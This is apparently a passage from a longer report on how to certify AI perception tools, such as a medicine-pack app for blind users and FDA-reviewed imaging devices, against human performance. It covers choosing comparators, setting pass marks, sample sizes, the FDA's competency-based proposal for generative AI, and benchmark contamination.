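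The median practitioner is closer to the care that people receive. But half of practitioners are better than the median, so their patients could get worse care from a tool that only matches it. Suppose doctors' sensitivities range from 70% to 95%, with a median of 85%, and their specificities are similar. Replacing them all with a tool at 86% would help patients whose doctor is at 70% and harm those whose doctor is at 95%. Burnell and colleagues would report the share of people that a system outperforms, which is more useful to a certifier than whether the system is above the median. This works only if each person has a single score, so the testers must first account for differences in threshold.

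Whether a tool is compared with generalists or specialists can determine the result. Software that reads retinal photographs could easily beat family doctors and still fall short of ophthalmologists. Many people with diabetes would otherwise get no examination at all, so requiring specialist performance could keep out a tool that would find disease in them. But someone who would have seen a specialist may skip the appointment after the tool gives an all-clear, and for that person the tool has replaced the specialist.

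The certifier should use the intended-use statement to identify who would make the decision if the tool did not exist, and choose them as the comparator. If a doctor reviews every output, the certifier should compare doctors using the tool with doctors working without it. If nobody can check the output, the certifier has to test the tool alone. Specialists' results are also worth publishing, because they show how much better the tool could be.

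Responses to the FDA's wording are mixed. Innolitics supports comparing open-ended outputs with a panel or the median clinician, as it already recommended for generated text. DHInsights finds it unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability or satisfy patients who doubt that the tools are safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls for rules that reflect providers' experience with these tools in complex clinical workflows, which seems to favor testing the clinician and device together.

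Lenz's objection that pass marks should come from a product's design requirements also applies here. The median clinician's score shows what people achieve, which may be more or less than the product's users need.

### A fair comparison for a blind user

A blind person who wants to identify a medicine pack may have a sighted relative nearby, a volunteer or a trained, paid agent available by video call, or no help at all.

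The app would easily beat no help. Among the 10,000 packs at home, a user who opened every pack would open all 200 wrong ones, compared with 10 when using the app. But even a poor app that caught only 60 of the 200 would prevent some errors, so beating no help doesn't show that an app is good. Many blind people already tell packs apart by touch, by where they keep them, or by their own labels, and the 2% of packs that are wrong are presumably the ones those methods failed to sort out. Participants without the app should be free to use their usual methods, which for partially sighted users may include reading some labels with a magnifier.

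A volunteer on a video call is harder for the app to match. The volunteer sees roughly what the app sees, but can ask the user to turn the object toward the window and then look again. The comparison is fair if the app can also ask for another picture. If it can't, testers still should not limit the volunteer to a single photograph, because that would remove a real advantage. A paid agent has the same advantage and more practice, so would probably do even better.

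Volunteers' availability also matters. Suppose volunteers catch 98% of wrong packs when they answer, but one call in ten goes unanswered. If users then give up and open the pack, the service catches 88%, less than the app's 95%. If they wait until someone answers, it catches 98%. Testers therefore need to find out what users do when no volunteer answers, as well as when the app abstains.

The video volunteer seems the best main comparator for this app, because the app replaces asking a sighted person. A maker that advertises its app as a replacement for a professional service should have to compare it with paid agents. The report should also include results for people working without help, since these show what the app offers someone who has nobody to ask.

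### Objections to human baselines

People may behave differently in a study than at work. The FDA guidance warns that readers know their answers will not affect any patient, and that they may change their behavior once they notice how common abnormal cases are. In the medicine-pack test, one pack in five is wrong, compared with one in fifty at home. Volunteers who notice this will probably become more suspicious, which would raise their sensitivity and lower their specificity. They may also tire after a few hundred packs, whereas a volunteer on a video call usually looks at only one.

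In a study that compares people's readings with and without the tool, these effects may partly cancel out because they influence both sets. They do not cancel when testers compare people with software working alone, because fatigue and suspicion affect only the people. The best remedy is to use decisions that people made in their normal work, as Elhakim and colleagues did with Danish mammograms. For the app, a video service could occasionally include a call from a tester holding a pack known to be wrong. If that is impractical, the testers could give each volunteer fewer packs and have a second group judge a set in which wrong packs are rare. A large difference between the groups would show that the main baseline is unreliable.

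Another objection is that equal scores can hide different errors. Suppose the app and a volunteer each miss 10 of the 200 wrong packs. The volunteer's misses are various packs in badly lit photographs, while the app's are all the same blood thinner in the wrong strength. Both have a sensitivity of 95%, but someone who takes that medicine is much less safe with the app.

Kang and colleagues found that models and people miss different questions. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people under the best conditions, yet it got 28 questions wrong that most people got right. Each of the 20 models correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people missed. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of those questions came from three benchmarks of detailed or real-world images, where small details may have been too hard for people to see on the screen.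 These comparisons use only four to nine people per question, so the count for any one model is approximate.

The best reply is to compare the answers case by case. A certifier can list the packs that most people judged correctly and the app got wrong, and look for a pattern. The list has to come from the app under test, because one model's failures are a poor guide to another's. Of the 518 questions that nearly everyone found easy, there were only two that at least nine of the eleven strongest models got wrong.

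If a person checks the tool's answer, it can help that the two make different errors. A person and a tool that each miss 5% of wrong packs would both miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent. A blind user alone at home doesn't get this benefit because nobody is there to check the answer by sight.

Finally, the human baseline may change as people start to use AI. If online participants secretly ask a chatbot during the study, the testers end up comparing one AI with another. Testing at least some people in person, without their phones, would show whether the online scores are too high.

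People's skills change more slowly. Doctors who rely on software may get worse at reading scans without it, or may learn from it and improve. If their median sensitivity fell from 85% to 80%, a tool at 82% that once failed the comparison would now pass without having improved. Blind users might also stop labeling their medicines because they trust the app. If the share of wrong packs then rose from 2% to 6%, the same app would let through 30 wrong packs in 10,000 instead of 10.

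A certifier can guard against this by keeping the original human scores as a fixed baseline and periodically testing new people on the same private cases. If the new people do better, the certifier has grounds to raise the standard for new tools. If they do worse, it should keep the old standard, because users need as much protection as before.

A certificate should also name the exact version of the tool and state when the testers measured both the tool and the people, because a claim that "AI" is better or worse than people may describe an old model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined published evaluations of language models and found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the testing took place. The typical paper tested a model that was already well behind the best one available at the time.

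## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

Suppose the medicine-pack app catches 95% of wrong packs and sighted volunteers catch 97%. The certifier could use any of four rules to decide whether the app is good enough.

| Rule | The app passes if |
|---|---|
| Performance goal | Its score is above a fixed number, such as 90% sensitivity |
| Non-inferiority | Its score is no more than a set margin, such as 5 points, below people's |
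| Superiority | Its score is above people's |
| Net benefit | The mistakes it prevents outweigh the trouble its false alarms cause |

Under any of these rules, a mediocre app could pass because the test happened to include packs that suited it. For a performance goal, Chen and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, which is to compare the goal with the end of the confidence interval instead of the score itself. The app's 190 out of 200 has a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%, so it would pass a goal of 90% but fail a goal of 92%. (IDx-DR would have failed its 85% sensitivity goal on this basis.)

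### What each rule assumes and how to game it

A performance goal is the rule that takes the least work, because the testers don't have to measure people. It assumes that somebody knows what score is safe and that the test packs are about as hard as the packs people have at home. The second assumption is easy to exploit. For example, the app misses a fifth of packs of the wrong strength, so a test without them would have given it a sensitivity of nearly 99%. A maker can also run private trials first and then propose a goal that it knows the app will beat.

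In a non-inferiority test, people judge the same packs as the app, so an unusually hard set doesn't count against the app alone. The rule assumes that people do the task well enough to be worth matching and that a shortfall within the margin is too small to matter. Easy packs still help the maker, because the app and the people will score about the same if both catch nearly every wrong pack. Bored volunteers also help, because they lower the human baseline. A wide margin helps most. If people miss 5% of wrong packs, a 5-point margin could pass an app that misses almost twice as many.

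Requiring the tool to outperform people avoids disputes over the margin, but weak volunteers make the requirement easier to meet, and with enough packs even a half-point advantage becomes statistically significant. The requirement also assumes that a tool is safe if it beats people, which is false where people do badly.

Net benefit comes closest to measuring what users care about, but someone has to specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one mistake, and how often wrong packs turn up at home. A maker who sets either number can often control the result.

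### Two pass marks from FDA decisions

In May 2025 the FDA authorized Allix5, software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. The classification order, reproduced by Innolitics, states that performance goals for this type of product "must be clinically justified". The company's goal was an area under the ROC curve of 0.64. That number was based on the performance of traditional risk models, according to the decision summary on Innolitics' site. Allix5 scored 0.70, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.72.

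That is a sensible basis, because doctors would otherwise use those models. But the summary reports no test of the older models on the same women, and the score depends heavily on the mix of women. In 439 of the 77,511 exams, the woman already had a cancer that doctors diagnosed soon after the mammogram. Without those exams, the score fell to 0.66, so fewer than 1% of the exams accounted for about two-thirds of the software's lead over the goal. Allix5 also narrowly passed this second analysis, which the company had planned in advance.

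Philips needed a non-inferiority margin for a system that lets pathologists read tissue slides on a screen instead of through a microscope. The system displays images but does not interpret them. Eleven pathologists read cases both ways, four weeks apart, and a panel counted the diagnoses that differed from the original by enough to change the patient's treatment. The FDA's decision summary gives the rate of these differences as 5.8% on screen and 5.7% through the microscope. The interval for the difference between the two rates ran from −1.0 to 1.2 points, well within the 4-point margin.

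The summary's account of the study gives no reason for choosing a margin of 4 points. Philips may have carried it over from the original 2017 version, for which Innolitics lists the same margin. The FDA found that version to be 0.4 points worse than the microscope. Four points is generous compared with the microscope's 5.7% rate of serious disagreements. With a confidence interval this narrow, the new system could have produced serious disagreements in about 8.6% of readings, about 50% more than with the microscope, and still passed. The actual result would have met a margin of 1.5 points.

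Outsiders can't always check the pass mark. In 2018 the FDA authorized ContaCT, which alerts specialists to possible blocked arteries in the brain. The public decision summary, available from Innolitics, gives its sensitivity as 87.8% and its specificity as 89.6%, but the FDA blacked out the performance goals it had to meet. A certifier of perception tools should publish the pass mark and the reason for it, because users can't otherwise tell a demanding test from an easy one.

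### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for accepting human-level performance is that it leaves users no worse off. If a blind person would otherwise call a volunteer who catches 98% of wrong packs, an app that catches 98% offers the same protection at any hour. A stricter pass mark would keep the app off the market, and people would continue to rely on volunteers who are no more accurate.

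The argument for setting the pass mark at human performance is weak where people do badly. Claire is an AI imaging system that looks for cancer at the edges of tissue removed during breast surgery. In its trial, surgeons using their usual methods found only 57 of 117 diseased edges (48.7%), according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026). A tool that only matched them would miss about half of the diseased edges.

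For users with no help, however, human-level performance may be too much to demand. Suppose an app catches 85% of wrong packs. If 200 of 10,000 packs are wrong, the app would reduce the number of wrong packs opened from 200 to 30 for a user who otherwise opens every pack. Refusing to certify the app because volunteers catch 98% would leave that user opening all 200.

But people who now call a volunteer may also switch to the app, and they would then open 30 wrong packs in 10,000 instead of 4. On these figures, the app would do more harm than good if more than about 87% of its checks replaced a call to a volunteer.

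A lower pass mark is easier to defend if somebody else will catch the tool's errors. The FDA reasoned that a scan showing a stroke that ContaCT missed would still go through the usual process, because radiologists read every scan, whereas a blind user alone at home has nobody to catch the errors.

A reasonable compromise is to set a minimum for every app, based on the harm a miss can do, and to require non-inferiority to volunteers if the app is likely to replace them. An app that met only the minimum could still get a certificate for use by people who have nobody to ask, if its maker told them how it compares with a volunteer.

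### A 2022 proposal about altered images

Human performance can also determine which poor-quality images a tool should handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes, for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, that a change to an image should not affect software's decision if it does not affect a person's.

To find out how much change people tolerate, the researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost, brightness and random noise. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they contained a car. The researchers measured the visible change in each image on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 and looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped. For frost, that point was 0.84.

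Software then had to be at least as accurate on images altered up to that limit as on the originals. It also had to keep its answers the same as often under larger changes as under barely visible ones, up to a separate limit based on how consistent people's answers were. Testers can check this second requirement without knowing the right answers.

ResNet50, an image classifier, failed both requirements for random noise because the test could not rule out a drop in accuracy, although the measured drop was less than half a percentage point. The rule is in effect a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, so even software unaffected by the noise would usually fail.

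Bad software can also meet the accuracy requirement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model that is right on a third of the original images passes because it is also right on a third of the altered ones. The proposal therefore works only as an addition to an accuracy goal. For the medicine-pack app, it would mean that if volunteers can read a label in dim light, the app should too. The limits would need new measurements, since people who can take their time will probably tolerate more alteration than people who have a fifth of a second.

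### Why sensitivity and specificity need separate goals

With a single goal for overall accuracy, a useless app would score better than the real one. At home, an app that passed every pack would be right 98% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the real app.

Adding sensitivity and specificity together avoids this problem but gives a percentage point of each the same weight. Among 10,000 packs at home, losing a point of sensitivity means missing 2 more wrong packs, while losing a point of specificity means 98 more false alarms. The maker also can't be left to choose which measure to report, because reporting only the higher one can make an AI look much better. Claire's AI, tested without a surgeon, had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 25% at one threshold, and 45% and 70% at another.

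Separate goals prevent this, but they don't help a certifier choose between two settings that meet both. Net benefit does, by converting false alarms into the same unit as caught packs:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ k

Here k is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. For every 10,000 packs at home, the table gives the number of wrong packs caught, minus one for every k false alarms. It compares the app with opening every pack and with asking a sighted person about every pack. We assume that the sighted person is always right and that each unnecessary question does as much harm as a false alarm.

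| k | Use the app | Open every pack | Ask about every pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6 | 0 | −1,760 |
| 10 | 92 | 0 | −780 |
| 100 | 180 | 0 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 189 | 0 | 190 |

The app is the best of the three choices if a miss is between about 5 and 880 times as bad as a false alarm. For an antacid, the user may be better off without the app, and for a drug that could kill, it may be better to ask every time. Chen and colleagues suggest judging clinical usefulness with decision curve analysis. This plots net benefit over a range of these ratios, so nobody has to settle on one.

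The formula can also compare thresholds. Suppose a more cautious setting has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%. Per 10,000 packs, it catches 6 more wrong packs and raises 980 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if a miss is more than about 163 times as bad as a false alarm.

Prevalence matters just as much. With k at 5, the app does slightly more harm than good at home. If the maker instead calculated from the 1,000 test packs, where one in five was wrong, the same formula would give a net benefit of 174 wrong packs per 1,000.

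The pass mark in Claire's trial measured benefit to patients but ignored unnecessary tissue removal. More than 1% of patients had to end up with cancer-free tissue edges because surgeons used the device. The result was 7 of 206, or 3.4%, with an interval of 1.4% to 6.9%. False alarms led surgeons to remove at least one extra piece of tissue from 67 patients, more than nine for each patient who benefited. The FDA accepted this partly because the extra cuts had no apparent effect on complications or patients' satisfaction. It did not explain the choice of 1%, beyond saying that the result surpassed "a minimally important clinical difference".

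### How many packs the test needs

The number of cases depends on how sure the certifier wants to be. The calculations below use two-sided 95% confidence, so an app exactly at the pass mark passes by luck about 2.5% of the time. They also use 80% power, meaning an app as good as its maker believes has an 80% chance of passing.

For a sensitivity goal, only wrong packs count. If the goal is p₀ and the app's true sensitivity is p₁, the number needed is:

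n = [1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

With a goal of 90% and a true sensitivity of 95%, the test needs (0.588 + 0.183)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 240, wrong packs. The app would have to catch at least 226 of them to pass. At home, where 2% of packs are wrong, the testers would have to follow about 12,000 ordinary uses to see that many. With the 200 wrong packs in the original test, the app would have had only about a 70% chance of passing.

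For non-inferiority, the app and a person judge each wrong pack. Packs that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between them, so the calculation depends on how often they disagree. If they are equally good overall:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of packs on which they disagree ÷ margin²

With disagreement on 10% of wrong packs and a margin of 5 points, n is 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0025, or about 315. This figure assumes a large pool of volunteers. With only a handful, differences between them would add to the uncertainty.

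| What the maker wants to show | What is actually true | Wrong packs | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 90% | 95% | 240 | 12,000 |
| Sensitivity above 90% | 93% | 720 | 36,000 |
| Within 5 points of people | Equal | 315 | 15,750 |
| Within 2 points of people | Equal | 1,960 | 98,000 |
| Better than people | 5 points better | 310 | 15,500 |
| Better than people | 2 points better | 1,960 | 98,000 |

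(The last four rows assume disagreement on 10% of wrong packs.)

The pass mark therefore greatly affects the maker's costs, because tightening the margin from 5 points to 2 requires six times as many packs. The 5-point margin is cheaper but less protective, since an app that was truly 2 points worse than people would still pass about 40% of the time.

Specificity needs its own sample size calculation. Showing that it is above 85% when it is truly 90% takes about 365 right packs. But if each goal has 80% power and the results are independent, the app has only a 64% chance of meeting both. Right packs are easy to find, so the simplest remedy is to test far more than 365 of them. Nearly all the remaining risk of missing a goal then comes from sensitivity.

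The certifier must fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Suppose that in a test of 315 wrong packs, the volunteers catch 300 and the app 290, and they disagree on 32. The app is about 3 points worse, and the confidence interval extends to nearly 7 points worse. The app fails with a margin of 5 points but would pass with 7. A maker who knows this has a strong incentive to argue for 7, and some of its arguments may sound convincing.

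The comparator has to stay fixed too. Innolitics reports that the FDA summary for HALO, another stroke-alert tool, describes its accuracy as "equivalent" to that of an earlier device. If each new product could be 2 points worse than the one before, the fifth successor could be 10 points worse than the original. Claire's plan for future updates avoids this by requiring each new version of the AI to be non-inferior to the version the FDA authorized, not to the latest update.

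### Rare, severe errors

A 90% sensitivity goal offers little protection against an error that is rare but could kill, such as passing the wrong strength of a blood thinner. A short test with no such errors proves very little. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% after 2,995 trials, so about 3,000 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

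After n trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. A single error raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,740. Even a good app may fail this test. An app with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted maximum, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

The certifier also has to define a trial. Three thousand ordinary uses would include about 60 wrong packs, perhaps none of them a blood thinner. If no dangerous error occurred, the testers would have shown that such errors are rare in daily use, but perhaps only because users rarely hold a blood thinner in the wrong strength. To show that the app can tell the strengths apart, the testers would need 3,000 trials in which the user did hold one.

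### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Testers are unlikely to find 3,000 different boxes of blood thinner, so they may reuse a few photographs. Running one photograph ten times shows whether the app gives a consistent answer, but not how well it would read another pack. Chen and colleagues treat repeated measurements on the same patient as a test of precision, separate from accuracy. Such tests are worth running, especially for software that relies on a phone's camera, because small changes in light or angle can alter its answer.

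Suppose testers run 24 photographs ten times each. That makes 240 runs, apparently enough for the sensitivity goal. If the app always gives the same answer to the same photograph, though, the testers have only 24 results. If its answers vary a little, the runs are worth slightly more:

effective number of cases = total runs ÷ [1 + (runs per photograph − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is 1 if the app's repeated answers to the same photograph always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. At 0.8, the 240 runs provide as much information as 240 ÷ 8.2, or about 29, independent cases. New photographs of the same box in different light add more information than repeated runs, but less than photographs of new boxes.

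In the Philips study, the pathologists made 3,494 readings with each method, but from only 952 cases. If every reading had been independent, the interval around the 5.8% rate would have run from about 5.0% to 6.6%. The interval in the FDA's summary runs from 3.9% to 8.5%, about as wide as 400 independent readings would produce, presumably because the same cases and pathologists appear many times.

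Ordinary use of the medicine-pack app would have the same problem. A user who checks the same box every morning for a month contributes 30 uses but only one box, so testers who need 12,000 uses should spread them over many users and medicines.

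## Testing tools that give open-ended answers

The medicine-pack app answers one question, so its testers only need to collect packs. A general description app accepts any question about any picture. One user might ask whether two socks match, and another whether the road is clear.

Scoring an app's answers to a random sample of users' questions would give a fair estimate of its average accuracy but reveal little about rare, dangerous questions. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about crossing a road. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three of these, and getting all three wrong would lower the app's score by only 0.1 percentage points. A new app also has no user questions to sample. Once people start using it, they will change what they ask as they learn what it does well.

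The FDA sees the same difficulty with generative medical devices. In its August discussion paper, the agency wrote that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Generative AI may also respond differently to the same input, as *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* points out. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a different word early on can change the rest of a description.

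Testers can see how much this matters only by running each question more than once. Suppose two apps both score 90% on a set of kitchen questions. One always gets the same 90% right, while the other has a 90% chance of being right on each question. Asking the second app three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy to about 97% if the runs are independent, but asking the first app again would gain nothing.

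### An exam modeled on medical training

DHInsights compares the FDA's proposed "competency-based" approach to medical school exams, which don't cover every patient a student might meet. Examiners would test the finished device on a range of abilities, and it would then have to perform well in real or realistic conditions. The device's position on the two-axis risk grid would determine how much testing it needs.

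The FDA calls the exam stage benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The last column of the table gives invented examples of how a certifier might adapt each element to a description app.

| Group | Element | What the FDA would probe | Possible test for a description app |
|---|---|---|---|
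| Safety | Recognizing danger | Reacting too little or too much | Mentions the pan handle over the edge without being asked |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Trick prompts, emotional pressure, needless refusals | Won't call a road safe to cross, even if the user insists |
| Safety | Showing uncertainty | False confidence | Admits that the stove controls are out of view |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task performance | Guidelines, drug interactions | Tells bleach from vinegar |
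| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, hasty conclusions | Asks for another picture when a label faces away |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | Doses, unit conversions | Reads "0.5 mg" and not "5 mg" |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, encouraging overreliance | Gives directions a blind person can follow |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, long conversations | Puts the knife in the same place however the user asks |
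| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Demographics, accents, literacy levels | Understands questions in a strong regional accent |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Human approval before irreversible actions | Checks with the user before ordering a refill |

The last element applies only to devices that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

According to Hall Render, the manufacturer would fix the scope, methods, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks before testing. Innolitics adds that the judges would have to be independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA is also considering whether outside organizations could run the benchmarks or maintain the test data, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. A shared benchmark run by such an organization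 would be especially useful for description apps, because each maker could otherwise choose pictures that suit its own product.

### Five ways to confirm the result

A tool that scores well on an exam may not perform well in daily use, so the FDA describes five ways to check whether it does, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure to the device.

Retrospective evaluation is the easiest kind of test. Testers run the device on inputs from real patients, adding synthetic ones where they have too few. For a description app, the real inputs could be pictures and questions that blind people had already sent to a volunteer service and agreed to share. Nobody acts on the app's answers, so wrong ones can't hurt anyone. But the pictures are fixed, so testers can't find out what would have happened if the app had asked for a better one.

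In a shadow deployment, the device runs during normal work while testers record its outputs without using them in the patient's care. For example, a blind person could talk to a volunteer on a video call while the app silently answers the same questions. This test includes real clutter, bad light and awkward questions, but it doesn't show what the person would have done after hearing the app's answer.

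Standardized patients are actors trained to present the same case in the same way each time. The equivalent for a description app might be a staged kitchen, with bleach by the sink and a pan handle over the edge, and a participant who follows a script. Testers know the right answers because they arranged the room. They can also include dangers that would rarely turn up in a sample of ordinary use, though only those they think of.

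In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge a device's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from the device. Sighted people could judge outputs for household scenes, and mobility instructors might be better judges for street scenes. The judges may disagree. The professional film describers disagreed even with their own earlier error labels.

A prospective study recruits people in advance and follows them as they use the device, sometimes assigning at random who gets it. It gives the best evidence of whether the device helps or harms people, but is the slowest and most expensive option. The FDA does not expect every device to need one.

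The FDA says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to follow the approach. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Policy could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later.

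### What the exam adds and what it loses

A diagnostic accuracy study scores a set of separate answers. The competency-based approach also covers how a tool behaves over a conversation, such as whether it asks for missing information or gives in when a user keeps pressing. Those behaviors matter for a description app, but a two-by-two table cannot record most of them.

An exam gives a less meaningful error rate because its score describes only the questions that the examiners chose, whereas IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87% describes adults with a defined condition at ordinary clinics. If an exam has 50 questions on each of 20 tasks, an app that gets every road-crossing question wrong and everything else right will score 95%.

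Reporting each task separately would expose that failure. But even 50 correct answers out of 50 would show only that the error rate is below about 6%, and only for questions like those 50.

It is also harder to draw conclusions about questions that nobody tested. If testers choose packs at random from people's homes, the confidence interval also applies to the packs they didn't choose. An exam instead relies on the assumption that abilities go together. That is fairly safe for people, because someone who can find a knife on a counter can nearly always find a pan handle, but it is much less safe for AI. For example, Gemma-4 recognized nearly every crowded scene in the street-hazard study but missed almost half of the crossings.

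FDA researchers Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) cite similar evidence from medicine in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*. Models that did well on multiple-choice medical questions had significant trouble with more complex cases based on medical students' practical exams.

The two methods therefore support different claims about a description app:

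| Claim | Accuracy study | Competency exam with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads fewer than 5% of route numbers on stationary buses in daylight | Yes, with enough buses | Only if it contains an accuracy study of buses |
| Says when a picture is too dark to read | Yes, with a set of unreadable pictures | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| Gives the same answer when a user rephrases a question | Not in the usual design | Yes, for the wordings tested |
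| Never calls a road safe to cross, even under pressure | No | No, although it can show that the app resisted every attempt made |
| Points out hazards in a kitchen without being asked | Yes, for a fixed list of hazards | Yes, for the kitchens tested |
| Accurately describes your surroundings | No | No |

A certifier could require an accuracy study for each function where an error could injure someone, and use the exam for behavior that should be the same everywhere, such as admitting uncertainty.

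### The case for treating AI like a clinician

Innolitics names three journal articles that the FDA's paper draws on. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, argue that device rules are "ill equipped" for generative AI. They say that nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before release, and that an assessment then would miss some of what the tool does later. They propose that the AI take certification exams, work under expert supervision as new doctors do, and recertify over time. The FDA could run this system, or a new public-private board could grant and withdraw certificates. Patel is a senior director at Google, which has a commercial interest in how regulators treat such products.

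Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel make a more specific proposal in *JAMA*. They start from the shortage of doctors. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) quotes them linking this shortage to demand for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes how licensing might work at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. The resulting license would last one or two years and might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone.

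The third article, by Oscar Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, gives the idea weaker support. It covers AI agents that carry out whole clinical workflows. According to *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, they present clinician-style qualification as a long-term option. They consider it less realistic than voluntary alternative routes to market and rules that adapt as evidence from real use comes in.

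Parts of the licensing model would suit a description app. A license for a limited scope resembles the certificate for particular functions suggested earlier, and a volunteer on a video call could supervise the app during a trial period. The exam would be harder to adapt, because doctors already have one with a large supply of human scores, while no comparable exam tests how well sighted people describe a kitchen. A certifier would have to write the questions, recruit people to answer them, and show that the scores predict safety at home.

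### Missing pass marks and familiar methods

Someone also has to decide what score is good enough, so Lenz's objection about where pass marks come from applies here too. Fixing the pass marks in advance doesn't answer that objection. If an app leaves out the pan handle once in every 100 descriptions, the ten elements don't determine whether it should pass.

Lenz also says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which are standard steps in device development. Verification checks that a product meets its specifications, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. Covington likewise finds that the FDA's methods correspond to familiar ones, and adds that the agency has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

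The objection is largely right about the methods, and it weakens the argument that generative AI needs an entirely new system. But giving old methods a new name does little harm, and the list of elements could still be useful, because without it a maker might never test whether its app changes its answer to agree with a user who insists that the road looks clear.

This dispute predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

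*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies submitted more than 500 comments on the August paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes broad claims of "competency" because they imply humanlike ability. It wants tests of specific tasks under a defined intended use, with a report of where the system is reliable and where it is not. It also asks the FDA for examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough. The Chamber represents manufacturers and can be expected to want predictable requirements, but its argument for testing specific tasks is sound. The same argument supports certifying a description app one function at a time.

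Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is stronger for a description app because its users can't see what it got wrong.

Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health. Such a rule might also cover description apps, and it would reduce the advantage makers now get from keeping their claims vague.

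### When the exam is in the training data

A benchmark doesn't reliably measure a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training. This can happen by accident, because developers train large models on enormous collections of text and images that may include public benchmarks. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper lists this problem, called contamination, along with two other weaknesses of public benchmarks: they may not represent real use, and they saturate, meaning so many products score near the top that the test no longer separates them.

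Suppose 300 of an exam's 1,000 questions were in the training data. If the app gets 99% of those right and 80% of the rest, it scores (297 + 560) ÷ 1,000, or 85.7%, but it would score 80% on new questions. People outside the developer may be unable to tell which 300 questions raised the score, because training data is hard to trace.

One way to check for memorization is to change the questions slightly. Garcia and colleagues cite a study that did this with a programming benchmark and found that the average performance of 51 models fell by 39.4%. They take this as a sign of possible overfitting, though some of the changed tasks may have been harder. For a description app, testers could recreate a public photograph of a kitchen with the knife on the other side of the board. A model that relied on a memorized caption would still describe the knife in its original position.

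Keeping the exam private is safer but not enough by itself. If the app sends each picture to a model on another company's servers, that company receives the exam during the test. The certifier would need a contract that forbids the company from keeping the pictures or training on them, and should regularly replace some of the questions in case the contract doesn't prevent this.

### Using a language model as the grader

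Open-ended answers are also slow to grade. If a person needs two minutes to check each answer, grading an app's answers to 10,000 different questions takes more than 330 hours. A language model could do it far faster. The FDA's paper leaves this option open, stating that its expectations about independent judges "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics reads this as permission to use an independent and qualified model, which goes a little far because the paper sets no policy.

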